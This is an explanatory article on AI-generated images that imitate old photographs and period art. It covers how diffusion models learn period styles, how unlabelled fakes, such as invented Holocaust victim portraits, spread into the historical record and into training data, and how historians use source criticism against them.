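# Synthetic images in the historical record and in AI training data

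## What a synthetic historical image is and how it spreads

A synthetic image is a picture made wholly or largely by an AI image generator, usually from a written description. An archival-style image is a synthetic image that imitates an old photograph or a work of period art. For example, a request for a street market in 1910 can produce a picture with the grain, fading and stiff poses of an old photograph, and a request for a portrait can produce one with the brushwork of a seventeenth-century Dutch painter. Archival-style images now appear in search results, online encyclopedias, stock libraries and family-history sites, often beside the genuine material they resemble.

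Synthetic historical images have led to two disputes. Historians and archivists disagree about how much the images damage the historical record, meaning the surviving evidence from which people reconstruct the past. Image generators learn from pictures on the web, which now include a great many generated ones, and computer scientists disagree about how much this degrades later generators. The disputes are connected because the same unlabelled file can mislead a reader and become training data for the next generator.

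### How a generator makes a picture

Many generators use a technique called diffusion, which is easiest to follow with a small example. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) supposes a collection of 500 cat pictures. A program adds a little random noise to each picture, like the speckle on an untuned television, then a little more, and continues for a fixed number of steps until only noise remains. At any point along the way the picture is a weighted mixture:

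noisy picture = a × clean picture + b × noise

Over the steps, a falls from 1 towards 0 while b rises from 0 towards 1. A neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) then trains on the reverse task, estimating the noise in a noisy picture. The added noise is known, so each wrong estimate can be used to correct the network's numbers. After enough corrections, the network can start from fresh noise and remove a bit at a time until it produces a picture of a cat that never existed.

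If the network also receives a caption with the noisy picture at every step, it learns which noise to remove for which words, and a user can later supply only a caption. *The Cow of Rembrandt* (Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti, 2025) describes the standard parts. A text encoder converts the caption into numbers, the network removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands the result to full size. Inside the network, a mechanism called cross-attention links each word of the caption to particular regions of the picture as the picture forms.

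A model's training data are the images and captions it learns from. In the survey *Image Generation Models*, Shirvani (2026) credits part of the field's recent progress to the supply of image-text pairs from social media and the wider internet. Ferrara and colleagues put the number of images in the billions, including artworks from online repositories such as WikiArt.

This procedure does not distinguish the features of an old photograph that belonged to the scene from those that came from the camera, the chemistry or a century of aging. When a model trains on a photograph captioned "Market Street, 1910", it treats the brown tones and grain the same way as the long skirts and horse carts, as patterns of pixels that tend to accompany certain words. Once it has learned such a pattern, it can apply it to any scene, including scenes that no camera ever recorded.

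Ferrara and colleagues studied this in one model, Stable Diffusion XL. They combined 80 everyday subjects with 50 artists and art movements in four phrasings, which gave 16,000 prompts, and mapped the parts of each picture that each word influenced most. On average, subject words and style words influenced different areas. For example, the word "giraffe" influenced the animal, while the name of the style influenced the background and texture. Rembrandt was the exception among the artists. His name and the subject tended to influence the same area, and a request for a cow in his style produced a cow wearing clothes. A request for a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, also produced a woman. This is probably because a subject or costume that appears often enough alongside a style in the training data can become part of that style, as brushwork does.

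A date can have the same effect as an artist's name. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) prompted three openly available models to show a person doing something timeless, such as farming or listening to music, in each of ten periods. Each model made ten pictures of each of 100 activities in every period, giving 30,000 images in total. No prompt mentioned a medium. A classifier sorted the images into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings, and colour or monochrome photographs. The table gives the most common style for some of the periods and its share of the images.

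| Period in the prompt | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | painting, 88% | painting, 86% | engraving, 93% |
| 19th century | painting, 58% | painting, 64% | engraving, 61% |
| 1910s | monochrome photograph, 75% | monochrome photograph, 82% | monochrome photograph, 73% |
| 1950s | monochrome photograph, 50% (no clear lead) | monochrome photograph, 54% | monochrome photograph, 66% |
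| 1970s | colour photograph, 91% | colour photograph, 85% | colour photograph, 33% (no clear lead) |

Prompting for a different style only partly worked. Even when the prompts specified photorealism and discouraged monochrome, 83% of Stable Diffusion XL's seventeenth-century images were engravings. For the 1910s, the prompts did replace the monochrome photographs, but mostly with paintings. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the classifier was only about 90% accurate on its validation images and all three models are older than the generators most people now use, but the general tendency looks solid.

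Synthetic images can imitate the visual style of a period much better than its contents. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also ran an automated search for anachronisms, which agreed with human judges 75% of the time. It flagged 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's images of the nineteenth century and 25% of its images of the 1930s. The anachronisms found across the three models included headphones in the eighteenth century and a laptop in the 1930s. Apparently the words "listening to music" produced headphones whatever the date in the prompt. Later models may well make fewer such mistakes, which would remove one of the easier ways to spot a synthetic image.

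According to *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT Image 1 builds a picture part by part, predicting each new part from those it has already made, rather than starting from noise. Users can also copy a style without naming it. With Google's *Nano Banana 2.1*, an image model in the company's Gemini chatbot, they can apply the texture, colour or style of any reference photo to a subject of their own, according to its product page. A single scan of a real 1910 print is enough to serve as the reference.

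### Photographs, primary sources and provenance

To make a photograph, someone has to put a camera in front of a real scene so that light from the scene changes a plate, a film or a sensor. Photographers have always staged scenes and retouched negatives, and their prints can mislead badly, but even a staged photograph records the people who posed for it. A synthetic image needs no such scene. Many real photographs influenced its pixels through training, but none of them ties a given detail to a given place or day.

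A primary source is a document, object or picture from the time that historians use it to study. Whether something qualifies therefore depends on the question. An engraving of a battle by an artist who stayed at home is weak evidence about the battle, but a good primary source for how the artist's public imagined battles. Historians may one day study a "photograph of 1910" generated in 2026 as a primary source for 2026, but it is not one for 1910, however well the model imitates photographs from that time.

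Researchers therefore cannot tell from appearance alone whether an image is genuine, and must rely on its provenance, the history of where it came from, who made it and who has held it since. A print in a town archive may come with the photographer's name, the date of deposit and a matching negative, while a file from a social network often has only a username and a caption. Poor provenance was already a problem with scans of genuine photographs, which circulate online with wrong dates and places. But before image generators, a convincing street scene of 1910 usually came from a camera, so a patient researcher had an original to look for.

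### Four kinds of synthetic historical image

Four kinds of synthetic image matter here, and they differ in how much real evidence they contain. Some show an invented event. A hypothetical example is a fake press photograph of a 1923 airship crash in a city that no airship visited. A researcher can at least look for the newspaper reports and official records that a real crash would have left.

An imagined view of a real event is harder to catch. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić mention that the scholar Fabian Offert found it difficult to generate colour pictures of 1930s fascist parades that didn't look like early Kodachrome film or colourised black-and-white photographs. A reader who looks up the parades will find ample confirmation that they took place, but this doesn't confirm the faces, banners and buildings in the picture.

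People also use AI to colour, sharpen or animate genuine photographs. In *What is ‘Nano Banana’?*, a family historian describes repairing photographs of ancestors for a book, nearly all of them faded and some torn or blurred. The writer did not want colour, asked the chatbot for suitable prompts, and found the results "print-ready". These pictures keep some value as evidence because the ancestors really did sit for a camera, but how much depends on the edit. Filling in a scratch on a plain backdrop invents almost nothing. Sharpening a blurred face can add detail missing from the original, which has to come from what the model learned from other faces. Adding colour or movement goes further, since a black-and-white print does not record the colour of a dress and a still picture does not record how a person walked. Whether a restored photograph counts as a synthetic image is a matter of degree,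 and a family album is unlikely to record how much was changed.

The remaining kind imitates an artist. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied a sample of 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used Nano Banana. The researchers, who work at Google, counted artists' names in the prompts without reading individual conversations. Rembrandt was named most often, while Edward Hopper ranked tenth and Johannes Vermeer twenty-third. To see what such a request produces, they used Nano Banana to turn a photograph of a co-author into a Rembrandt-style portrait. The risk is that viewers will mistake such a picture for the painter's own work, and imitations of Hopper and Vermeer have already appeared prominently in Google's search results.

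The category of synthetic historical images has loose boundaries. For example, Google's *4 tips for using Nano Banana to create amazing images* describes templates for picturing yourself in the styles of different decades. These templates turn a real photograph of a living person into an image of a past that person never had.

### From a post to a training set

Most people who make such pictures do not intend to deceive anyone, and the usual way these pictures enter the historical record does not require deception. Suppose a hobbyist generates a market scene in the style of 1910 and posts it on a social network with the note "made with AI". The note is part of the post, so if someone saves the picture and posts it again, perhaps on a page about old towns, the note is lost unless they repeat it. Some generators, including GPT Image 1 according to *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*, also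 write a machine-readable notice into the file, but it is not visible in the picture.

The new post has its own caption, "Market day, 1910", and a search engine indexes the picture under those words. A blogger looking for a market scene finds it through a search, or a contributor uploads it to a stock library or an encyclopedia, where its acceptance gives it some authority. Each new page looks like another source, although all the copies come from one file.

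A web crawl, an automated copy of large parts of the web, then picks up the picture. Developers build many training sets by collecting images from web crawls together with the text that accompanies them. Because the picture now carries the caption "Market day, 1910" instead of the hobbyist's note, it becomes an example of what 1910 looked like rather than of what AI pictures look like. The next model learns from it as it would from a genuine photograph and can generate more market scenes, which other people then post.

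Many synthetic images never reach a training set, because most are never copied, librarians may reject them, and developers filter their data. Those that do reach one do not necessarily make the next model worse. Researchers call this feared decline model collapse, and whether it happens depends heavily on how many genuine images remain in the training data. The effect on any one subject depends on how much genuine material exists about it. One synthetic image makes little difference to a city with thousands of old photographs online, but it would be a quarter of what a reader or crawler can find for a village with only three.

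The supply of candidates is very large. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put production across the company's tools at 4 billion images a week. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) had reported more than 3 billion a week. In the spring of 2025, when ChatGPT's image generation was a new craze, users made over 700 million images in about a week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. Google's output is of a similar order. Tucker-Ray and colleagues report more than 50 billion Nano Banana images by May 2026, less than a year after the model's launch.

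These are the companies' own counts of images generated, and a large share probably never leave the chat. The counts also do not separate archival-style images from logos, product shots and birthday cards. The closest measure comes from Tucker-Ray and colleagues, who rated how often users explicitly asked for the style of a particular artist, public figure or fictional character. The rate was highest in Chile, at 5.2% of conversations, and was 4.9% in the United States. These figures could overstate how often people request archival-style images, since they include cartoon characters, or understate it, since a request for "a photo from 1910" names nobody. If only one in a thousand images from OpenAI's tools resembled an old photograph or a period painting, that would still be more than half a million new ones every day.

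## The case that the historical record is being damaged

Many historians, archivists and fact-checkers believe that synthetic archival-style images are already damaging the historical record. They argue that viewers trust these images as they trust photographs, even though the images don't record a real scene. The images often show events that left few or no photographs, so little exists to contradict them, and people make them faster than anyone can check them. Once viewers know that fakes are common, they start to doubt genuine photographs as well.

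Most of the evidence for this argument consists of individual cases that fact-checkers and museums have exposed. There are some counts of posted fakes, mainly about Nazi concentration camps. The argument's proponents have offered examples, but no measurements, of lost trust in genuine photographs.

### Trust in photographs

The Auschwitz Memorial, the museum at the site of the former camp, wrote that people who look at a photograph trust that "a photographer stood in a real place, at a real moment". Its statement, which the British MP Onwurah (2026) reproduced in *The Auschwitz Museum*, called this an "implicit social contract" and described photographs of the camp as evidence, not illustrations. People who post AI images in the style of documentary photographs exploit that trust, even though no photographer took them.

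This part of the argument concerns why photographs count as evidence, so no survey could settle it. It is compatible with a long history of doctored photographs. Jürgen Zimmerer, a historian at the University of Hamburg, told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle's *Fact check* (2026) that images have always been controversial sources, and that dictatorships retouched them long before AI. He worries about how much authority pictures still have.

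A false picture of the liberation of Auschwitz appeared on Facebook, and Williams (2025) examined it for the Australian news agency AAP in *History being rewritten with AI images of The Beatles, Auschwitz liberation*. The prisoners' arms are in impossible positions, but the more serious fault is that the prisoners look well fed and well clothed, unlike the people in genuine photographs from January 1945. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald and Mittelbau-Dora memorials, has seen other pictures like this. He said in CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop"* (2026) that their makers want to suggest that conditions in the camps "weren't really that bad". The maker of the Facebook picture may not have had that aim, but a viewer who believes the picture is real could draw the same conclusion.

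Fakes also depict less painful subjects. *Fake AI history photos cloud the past*, a 2024 report by the news agency AFP published in The Star, describes a sepia picture of two fresh-faced blond men in front of a biplane. The caption presented them as Orville and Wilbur Wright at the time of their first powered flight. In real photographs, Orville has a moustache, and he and his taller brother wear flat caps. The plane in the fake also has no propeller. Jo Teeuwisse, a Dutch historian who debunks false claims online, told AFP that AI had caused "a tsunami of fake history".

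### Events with few photographs

Fact-checkers could expose the Wright brothers picture because genuine photographs of the brothers exist. Marina Amaral, an artist who adds colour to black-and-white photographs, told AFP that the fakes often show events that predate photography or "moments that are poorly documented". She feared that people would accept them as fact.

Roland Meyer, a media scholar at the University of Zurich, argued in Inside IT's *DSI Insights* (2026) that people make synthetic images of the past because smartphones have accustomed them to seeing pictures of almost everything that happens. They now expect pictures of the past as well, and an image generator can supply a statistically plausible one wherever none exists. One of his examples is "Versäumte Bilder" ("missed pictures"), a German exhibition that uses AI to show undocumented scenes from the lives of women scientists.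 The botanist Elisabeth Schiemann, one of these scientists, took part in the resistance to the Nazis and became a professor only at 65. The exhibition shows her as a generic young woman dancing through a Berlin street, with little resemblance to the few surviving photographs of her. Critics complained that such pictures made the real scientists invisible a second time.

Meyer also objects that filling a gap hides the reason for it. A historian would ask why so few pictures of these women survive, and a cheerful invented scene makes that question less likely to come up. He told DW that the results are "not a window into the past, but a mirror of our present". Commercial models learn from advertisements, stock photos and film stills as well as from historical documents, so the scenes they generate draw partly on doubtful material.

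A supposed photograph of the Ravensbrück concentration camp shows how hard it is to check an image when few originals exist. The historian Tobias Ebbrecht-Hartmann described it in Ynetnews' *AI-generated Holocaust images pose a new threat to historical truth* in January 2026. In the image, a nurse carries a smiling girl between barbed-wire fences. The Facebook caption named the nurse as Elzbieta Kowalska, a Polish woman whom the Nazis forced onto a death march. Ebbrecht-Hartmann found almost nothing verifiable about her, and another supposed photograph of her showed a different face. The landscape also did not match the camp's known terrain. He could compare the image with only 92 pictures in an SS album from 1940 and 1941 and a few taken just after the liberation. He concluded that it was very probably synthetic, but he relied on knowledge of the camp that few Facebook users have.

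Fake videos raise the same problem. DW's fact-checkers examined supposed security-camera footage of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. No authentic footage of the explosion exists, and one giveaway was a misspelt caption, "Momemnt of Explosion". Zimmerer objects that a fake video makes an event nobody filmed look clearer than it is, since historians can only approximate it.

DW considers the danger greatest for periods when film cameras existed, since most viewers know that nobody filmed ancient Rome. Another video in its report shows American soldiers holding the flag on Iwo Jima in 1945, with the camera gliding towards their faces. Its maker generated it from the famous photograph using the video generator Veo, whose watermark is still visible. DW states that no authentic footage of this moment exists, but a Marine cameraman, Bill Genaust, filmed the flag-raising in colour. A viewer who has heard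 of his film could easily mistake the fake for it.

It is unclear whether fakes concentrate on poorly documented events. Amaral offered this as an impression, and many published cases contradict it. There are plenty of photographs of the Beatles and the Wright brothers. AFP's own examples include synthetic pictures of the shooting of Lee Harvey Oswald, a shooting that American television broadcast live. Fame may explain the choice of subject better than a lack of photographs does. Even if most fakes are of well-documented subjects, a weaker form of the argument holds, because a fake does more harm where there is little to compare it with.

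### Altered photographs and invented events

Some fakes start from a genuine photograph and could displace it. In *AI fakes distort Australia's past*, Driver (2025), writing for AAP, examined a picture of a man painting the Sydney Harbour Bridge. Someone had altered a real photograph from 1945 by substituting a different worker, narrowing the girder and changing the skyline. In another bridge picture, part of the scaffolding passes through the worker's chest. A picture of a boy on the racehorse Phar Lap seems to derive from a 1931 photograph of the trainer's son, but the boy wears Velcro shoes, which were not sold until the late 1950s. Someone who only vaguely remembers the original photographs could mistake these versions for them.

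Driver's railway example began as an April Fools' Day post showing a triple-decker train that had supposedly made its first journey in Australia on 1 April 1952. According to the caption, the operators gave up after six months because the train swayed at speed and had trouble in tunnels. Gabrielle Sexton, a curator at the National Railway Museum in Port Adelaide, told Driver that it "was not a real train". Other accounts had reposted the picture at other times of year, when readers had less reason to suspect a joke.

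People have also invented whole events. In March 2023, Vice's *People Are Creating Records of Fake Historical Events Using AI* described slideshows on a Reddit forum for the image generator Midjourney. One showed the "Great Cascadia" earthquake and tsunami, a magnitude 9.1 disaster that supposedly devastated the west coast of North America in 2001. The slideshows imitated news coverage, with images of press conferences and the cleanup. Their makers were not necessarily trying to fool anyone. The maker of a series about a solar storm in July 2012 explained in the comments that it was a "what-if" scenario about a real solar eruption that month.

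Seismograph records are enough to disprove the invented Cascadia earthquake, but people who worry about invented events have harder cases in mind. Peter Stanley, a historian at the University of New South Wales, recognised a fake Gallipoli photograph partly because it showed a helmet that soldiers did not have until after the campaign. He called it "a laughable forgery", but asked Driver how long it would be before skilfully faked "previously unseen" pictures appeared of disputed episodes, such as the massacre at Coniston.

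In *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a report for the Swiss defence agency armasuisse, Meier (2025) argued that autocratic governments could use the method behind the Cascadia pictures over many years to rewrite their own history and prepare their people for war. The closest actual case comes from Mykola Makhortykh, who studies AI and the memory of atrocities at the University of Bern. He told Wise (2025), in *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology*, that pro-Kremlin groups use AI to show Second World War soldiers alongside the forces invading Ukraine. Those pictures are propaganda about the past, but they are not fake records of an invented event.

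### More fakes than anyone can check

The largest known set of cases concerns Holocaust victims. In May 2025 the Auschwitz museum noticed Facebook pages that copied its posts about victims and changed the photographs. One page replaced the grainy photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman deported to Auschwitz in 1942, with a polished portrait, according to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*.

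Other pages changed the biographies too. CP24's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025) traced a post about Hannelore Kaufmann, supposedly a 13-year-old from Berlin who loved her tricycle and died in Auschwitz. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust remembrance centre, has a record of a girl by that name, but she lived in western Germany and died in Sobibor. Provereno's *Holocaust for Sale* (2025) found several different faces for Bluma Kestenberg, supposedly born in 1928. The only women it found under that name in Yad Vashem's database were born in 1889 and 1909.

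A few of the people in these posts are still alive and can dispute them. Peter Kraus, a retired doctor in Queensland, told Summers (2026), in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, that a vintage-looking portrait of him aged eight was "not of me". Kraus wore glasses as a boy, and the boy in the picture does not. The post also gave the wrong birth year and country and claimed he was sent to Auschwitz, which he never reached. Anyone can check the story against Kraus's published memoir, but most of the people named in such posts left much less evidence of their lives.

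The usual motive seems to be money. A BBC investigation in August 2025 traced many of the images to a network in Pakistan whose members earned money from Facebook for popular content. Provereno estimated that one post with 9,600 likes could have earned its owner about $77, which gives owners a reason to post often. The pages Provereno studied each published 10 to 50 posts a day, and the BBC found history pages publishing more than 50. Iris Groschek, a historian at the Hamburg memorials, told AFP that some sites posted such content once a minute, CBS News reported.

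These figures describe the busiest pages and include posts that were not fake historical photographs. The most systematic count is in *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* (Possin, 2026), a study for the memorial at the former Neuengamme camp near Hamburg. Possin collected 50 images and 50 videos posted on Facebook between June and early August 2026. He first searched for Neuengamme, then added posts that Facebook recommended or that turned up in general searches for concentration camps.

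| What Possin counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts behind the 100 posts | 60 |
| Median likes per post | 115 |
| Most likes for one post | 2,307 |
| Images that Meta, Facebook's owner, labelled as AI | 52% |
| Videos that Meta labelled as AI | 16% |
| Posts with no label from Meta or the account | 56% |
| Posts in black and white | 61% |

None of the posts went viral, and Possin concluded that the problem is their number rather than the reach of any single one. His figures may understate their reach because he searched for recent posts, which had had little time to collect likes. The BBC reported tens of thousands of likes and shares for fake Auschwitz scenes. The figure of 60 accounts should also be treated with some caution because he deliberately avoided taking too many posts from any one account. More importantly, he collected only fakes, so his count cannot show what share of all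 camp pictures on Facebook are fake. The Auschwitz museum has said that a growing share of Facebook's results for "Auschwitz" are fabrications, but no published count supports this.

Possin's description of the posts gives some support to Meyer's view that generators recycle familiar pictures. Prisoners in striped clothing appeared in 81% of the posts and barbed wire or fences in 69%, while only 11% showed dead or badly injured prisoners. Facebook's rules on violent content may partly explain the last figure. The most common theme was solidarity among prisoners, followed closely by grateful survivors with their liberators. Possin concluded that the posts romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down.

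Checking a picture takes much longer than posting one. AAP's fact-checkers consulted survivors, relatives, curators and biographers to check a handful of pictures. No one has counted how many fakes go unchecked, but the difference in effort is so large that this part of the argument is probably right. Visual giveaways have also become less useful. In 2024 Amaral and Teeuwisse still believed they could recognise fakes by eye, though Teeuwisse thought it "only a matter of time" before that became hard. By January 2025 Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, was telling Williams that generators no longer got fingers wrong.

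### Doubt about genuine photographs

The fakes could also lead people to reject real evidence. Makhortykh (2024), in *AI and the Holocaust*, a report for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, called this the "liar's dividend". Someone who wants to deny an atrocity only has to point out that AI can produce convincing pictures and suggest that the real ones came from AI too. Makhortykh thought this might do more harm than the fakes.

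Pawel Sawicki, the Auschwitz museum's spokesman, fears that deniers will exploit the invented victims, as Provereno reported: "If fake victims appear, someone may claim that the rest was fabricated as well." He told the BBC that commenters had already begun to dismiss photographs in the museum's own posts as AI-generated. In January 2026, dozens of German memorials and archives wrote in an open letter that users "increasingly question even authentic historical documents" (Arolsen Archives, *Consistent action against AI-generated Holocaust distortions on social media platforms*).

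Meier gives a more detailed example, although it concerns current news. An Israeli journalist used software, probably AI-based, to enlarge genuine low-resolution photographs of Hamas leaders, then posted them. The enlargement made them look synthetic, and commenters accused him of sharing fakes. The same could happen to a family or an archive that sharpens an old photograph before publishing it.

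These examples show that some people now reject genuine pictures, but not how many do or whether the number is growing. Sawicki did not say how common the comments were, and the memorials gave no figures to support the word "increasingly". *High-Risk Memories?*, a 2026 audit of how AI systems depict wartime atrocities in Ukraine, describes the long-term consequences for remembrance as "unclear". Ebbrecht-Hartmann has a related fear that fakes will gradually become reference points in visual archives, but this is a prediction.

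Some suspicion might be useful. Walsh told Williams that a little part of him hoped social media would fill up with such images until people treated it as entertainment and went elsewhere for facts. But one of the places they would need to go is the museum whose photographs commenters dismissed as AI.

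## The case that historians can cope, as they did with older fakes

Other scholars think historians can deal with synthetic images using methods they already have. People have faked photographs for almost as long as they have taken them, and historians learned to ask where a picture came from before treating it as evidence. On this view, a picture of unknown origin deserves little weight, however real it looks. Some people also think synthetic pictures of the past can be useful in teaching and museums, provided their makers say that the pictures are synthetic.

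### Altered photographs since the 1840s

The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *First Major Exhibition Devoted to History of Manipulated Photography Before Digital Age* announced "Faking It", a 2012 show of some 200 altered photographs from the 1840s to the 1990s. Many of the alterations made up for technical limits. Early plates often turned the sky into a blotch, so landscape photographers such as Gustave Le Gray printed the land from one negative and the sky from another. *When Photographs Lie* (Taylor, 2026) traces hand-colouring back to the 1840s and describes how people used a sharp object to scrape someone out of a tintype, a photograph on a thin sheet of metal.

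Other altered photographs fooled people. In 1857 George Washington Wilson cut out separate portraits of society figures, arranged them as a crowd and photographed the collage. His gallerist, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, received "numerous inquiries" about when and where these people had gathered. In the 1860s William Mumler used multiple exposures to make portraits in which a ghost stood behind the sitter. After his trial, the *New York World* asked in May 1869 who could trust a photograph again, and worried that "the historian of future times" would be confused. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, by the philosopher Habgood-Coote (2023), quotes this column because it closely resembles present warnings about AI.

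Political fakes followed soon after. In 1871, after the fall of the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government, Eugène Appert sold a series of pictures of the Commune's crimes. He photographed the real streets, posed actors separately, replaced their heads with those of known Communards and retouched the result. One caption gave the time of a massacre as half past four on 26 May. In the 1930s a historian recognised that the scenes were staged but still took the pictures for real photographs rather than composites.

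The Soviet Union altered genuine photographs on a larger scale. Tate, which holds the collection of the designer David King, has two versions of a picture of Stalin with party delegates in April 1925. By 1939 retouchers had removed six of the ten men Tate identifies in the original. King could expose such changes largely because the Communist International had sent huge quantities of photographs to western Europe in the 1920s and 1930s, beyond the reach of Soviet censors. From the 1970s he found unaltered copies in second-hand bookshops and news agency archives and compared them with the Soviet versions. Synthetic images are in one respect a milder threat than Soviet retouching, because making a fake does not destroy the genuine photograph in an archive.

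Historians kept using photographs productively despite a great deal of known fakery. An article for the American Historical Association goes further. It says people once feared that the printing press and photography would undermine historical evidence, and "in each case, they were proven wrong". That conclusion is too hasty, because museums can only exhibit the fakes that somebody caught, and we can't tell from those how many went unnoticed.

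Habgood-Coote builds a more careful argument on this history, in reply to another philosopher, Regina Rini. Rini holds that people can learn from a recording without trusting whoever made it, much as they learn from seeing something themselves, and that deepfakes (AI-altered videos) would end this by forcing viewers to trust the maker. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers always depended on other people. Modern news photographs are fairly reliable because photographers follow rules against faking and their profession punishes those who break them. These rules developed slowly. American newspapers routinely altered pictures from the 1880s, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote, "Everybody 'fakes'." News photographers came to treat faking as a disgrace only later.

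Widespread fakery does not make all photographs worthless as evidence, since it did not do so in 1898. Habgood-Coote concludes that deepfakes make recordings somewhat less reliable, and that better rules about making and sharing them matter more than better detection software. His view fits the Auschwitz Memorial's idea of an "implicit social contract" behind photographs, although he is more hopeful than the Memorial that people can repair the contract after others break it.

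### Source criticism

Historians use source criticism to work out what an item can prove. They ask who made it, when, and for whom, how people have kept it since, and what independent evidence agrees with it. Evidence is independent only if it does not derive from the item itself, so ten websites showing the same file count as one source.

The Library of Congress' *Solving a Civil War Photograph Mystery*, for example, examines a print titled "General Grant at City Point." It shows Ulysses S. Grant, the commander of the Union armies in the American Civil War, on horseback in front of his troops. Grant made City Point, Virginia, his headquarters in June 1864, so a genuine photograph would date from then or later.

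The print carries the line "Copyright 1902 by L.C. Handy". Levin Handy was born in 1855, so he was about nine when Grant reached City Point, and he claimed the copyright 38 years later. These dates don't prove the picture is fake. Handy's uncle, Mathew Brady, had supervised much of the photography of the war, and Handy had access to the negatives, so he could have printed a genuine old one. The Library thinks he wanted to illustrate Grant's importance in the war, and the copyright suggests he also hoped to sell the print.

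The Library's staff then looked for an original among the surviving wartime photographs, many of which the Library now holds, and found three. Grant's head came from a portrait taken at Cold Harbor, Virginia, in June 1864. The body and the horse belonged to another general, Alexander McCook, whose portrait was probably taken near Washington. The "troops" were Confederate prisoners from a battle at Fisher's Hill. Finding the picture of the prisoners took some luck, because no keyword led to it and someone had to come across it while browsing.

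Independent evidence also showed that the scene was false. Grant should have had three stars on each shoulder by June 1864, but the rider has one. The horse has a white left hind ankle, which Grant's favourite horse, Cincinnati, did not have. The Library's staff also noticed scratches around the head and an awkward neck, but the scene can be shown to be false without them.

Suppose someone had instead used an image generator to produce a flawless picture, with three stars and the right horse. If it too had first appeared in 1902, with no negative and no earlier mention, a historian would still have good reason not to use it as evidence about 1864, but could not prove it was fake. Handy's montage was provably fake because he had reused three surviving photographs, whereas a generated picture need not contain recognisable pieces of any. Source criticism can therefore often show only that an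 image is unverified, much as it did for the supposed nurse at Ravensbrück. That is enough for a historian deciding what to cite, but less useful to a fact-checker whose readers want to know whether the image is fake.

The same questions can also clear a genuine picture of suspicion. If an archive catalogued a print in 1980, no AI image generator made it. One question is sometimes enough to expose a fake. The historian Sebastian Kubon told DW that he asks whether video existed at the time shown, which rules out footage of ancient Pompeii.

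Future historians will find pictures of the present harder to verify than older ones. They can check a supposed photograph of 1910 against records that mostly predate image generators, but they will have no such records for 2026. Finn, one of two historians interviewed by the University of Luxembourg, said that "our traditional methods of source criticism are quite challenged" by the amount of AI content produced today.

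### Openly declared re-creations

Historians have always had to imagine things their sources leave out. In *Reanimating the past?*, an article on the Science Museum Group's blog, Butterworth (2023) wrote that studying history requires filling gaps "responsibly" while recognising that they exist. Archaeologists at Pompeii have tried to do this with AI. DW reports that they used it to reconstruct the appearance of a man or woman killed in the eruption of AD 79. They based the picture on their excavations and presented it as a reconstruction.

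The objection raised by Zimmerer, the Hamburg historian, applies even to honest pictures like this one. He told DW that each time someone visualises a scene, it "excludes other possible interpretations that could equally exist". A label does not fix this, but a painted reconstruction on a museum wall has the same problem. Showing two or three different versions would help, and image generators make that easy.

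In schools and universities the dispute is partly about what to call such pictures. In August 2025 the American Historical Association suggested that students could ask AI to "produce a historical image" for a presentation. Mary Lewis, a historian at Harvard, objected in an article for the American Historical Association (2026) that AI can produce only simulations of historical images. She prefers to have students alter a real one. In 2024 her class examined posters from the Paris protests of May 1968, and each student then updated one for the present. One original mocked Charles de Gaulle's government for controlling the news. It showed rows of identical houses with aerials shaped like the Cross of Lorraine, a symbol of his wartime resistance. A student turned it into a comment on TikTok. Students could use AI if they submitted their prompts and reflected on how it affected the work, but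 none used it. The exercise teaches source criticism because students have to work out what the original meant before they can change it.

Popular video reaches far more people. Dan, whose account shows what it might be like to wake up in ancient Rome or plague-era London, says in the BBC's *'Amateur and dangerous': Historians weigh in on viral AI history videos* that he wanted to "bring history to life". In "Chloe vs History", an AI-generated modern young woman travels to places such as Tudor London and talks to the camera. Fake History Hunter's *AI review* (2026), from the website of the Dutch debunker Jo Teeuwisse, found that about 30 videos got millions of views and shares within a couple of months.

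Teeuwisse thought the videos looked impressive and some of the visual research was good. But Chloe meets a plague doctor in a beaked mask in 1348, about three centuries too early, and the streets are always muddy and the clothes always drab. Teeuwisse still welcomed anything that gets people interested in history. Many viewers believed Chloe was a real person, but probably few thought she had really visited the Tudors. The greater risk is that they will associate the beaked mask with 1348. Historical films carry the same risk of spreading errors, so this is a reason to demand better research rather than to reject the format.

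A more ambitious project uses generated text to study the past. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) argue that ordinary chatbots can imitate Victorian prose but bring modern ideas into it, because they learned from modern text. The researchers therefore trained a small language model from scratch on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, most of them British. More than a third of the collection consists of parliamentary and legal records.

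Grigorian and Yaghoobian then prompted the model with words for things the Victorians did not have, and treated its wrong answers as clues to how people of the time connected ideas. For "computer", it produced a passage about an enlarged, diseased lung. They explain this by saying that Victorian texts linked calculation to statistics, and statistics to death and disease. The explanation is ingenious but weakly supported. They present only one answer for each word, and 7% of the documents are medical, so the lung may have come up by chance.

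Their comparison of word associations is more promising. In TimeCapsule, "progress" is close to "dominion", "conquest" and "missionary", while in a model trained on modern text it is close to "improvement" and "machine". The models also differ in design, so some of the difference may not come from the Victorians, but a historian of the British Empire could follow it up in the original documents. Grigorian and Yaghoobian warn that the model is "not a proxy for Victorian consciousness", and that its sources underrepresent working-class and colonised people. Historians can use the generated text to decide where to look, and take their evidence from the genuine documents. Without its label, the text could mislead them, since two literary scholars made many mistakes when they tried to tell it from real Victorian prose.

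### Cost, lost labels and ordinary viewers

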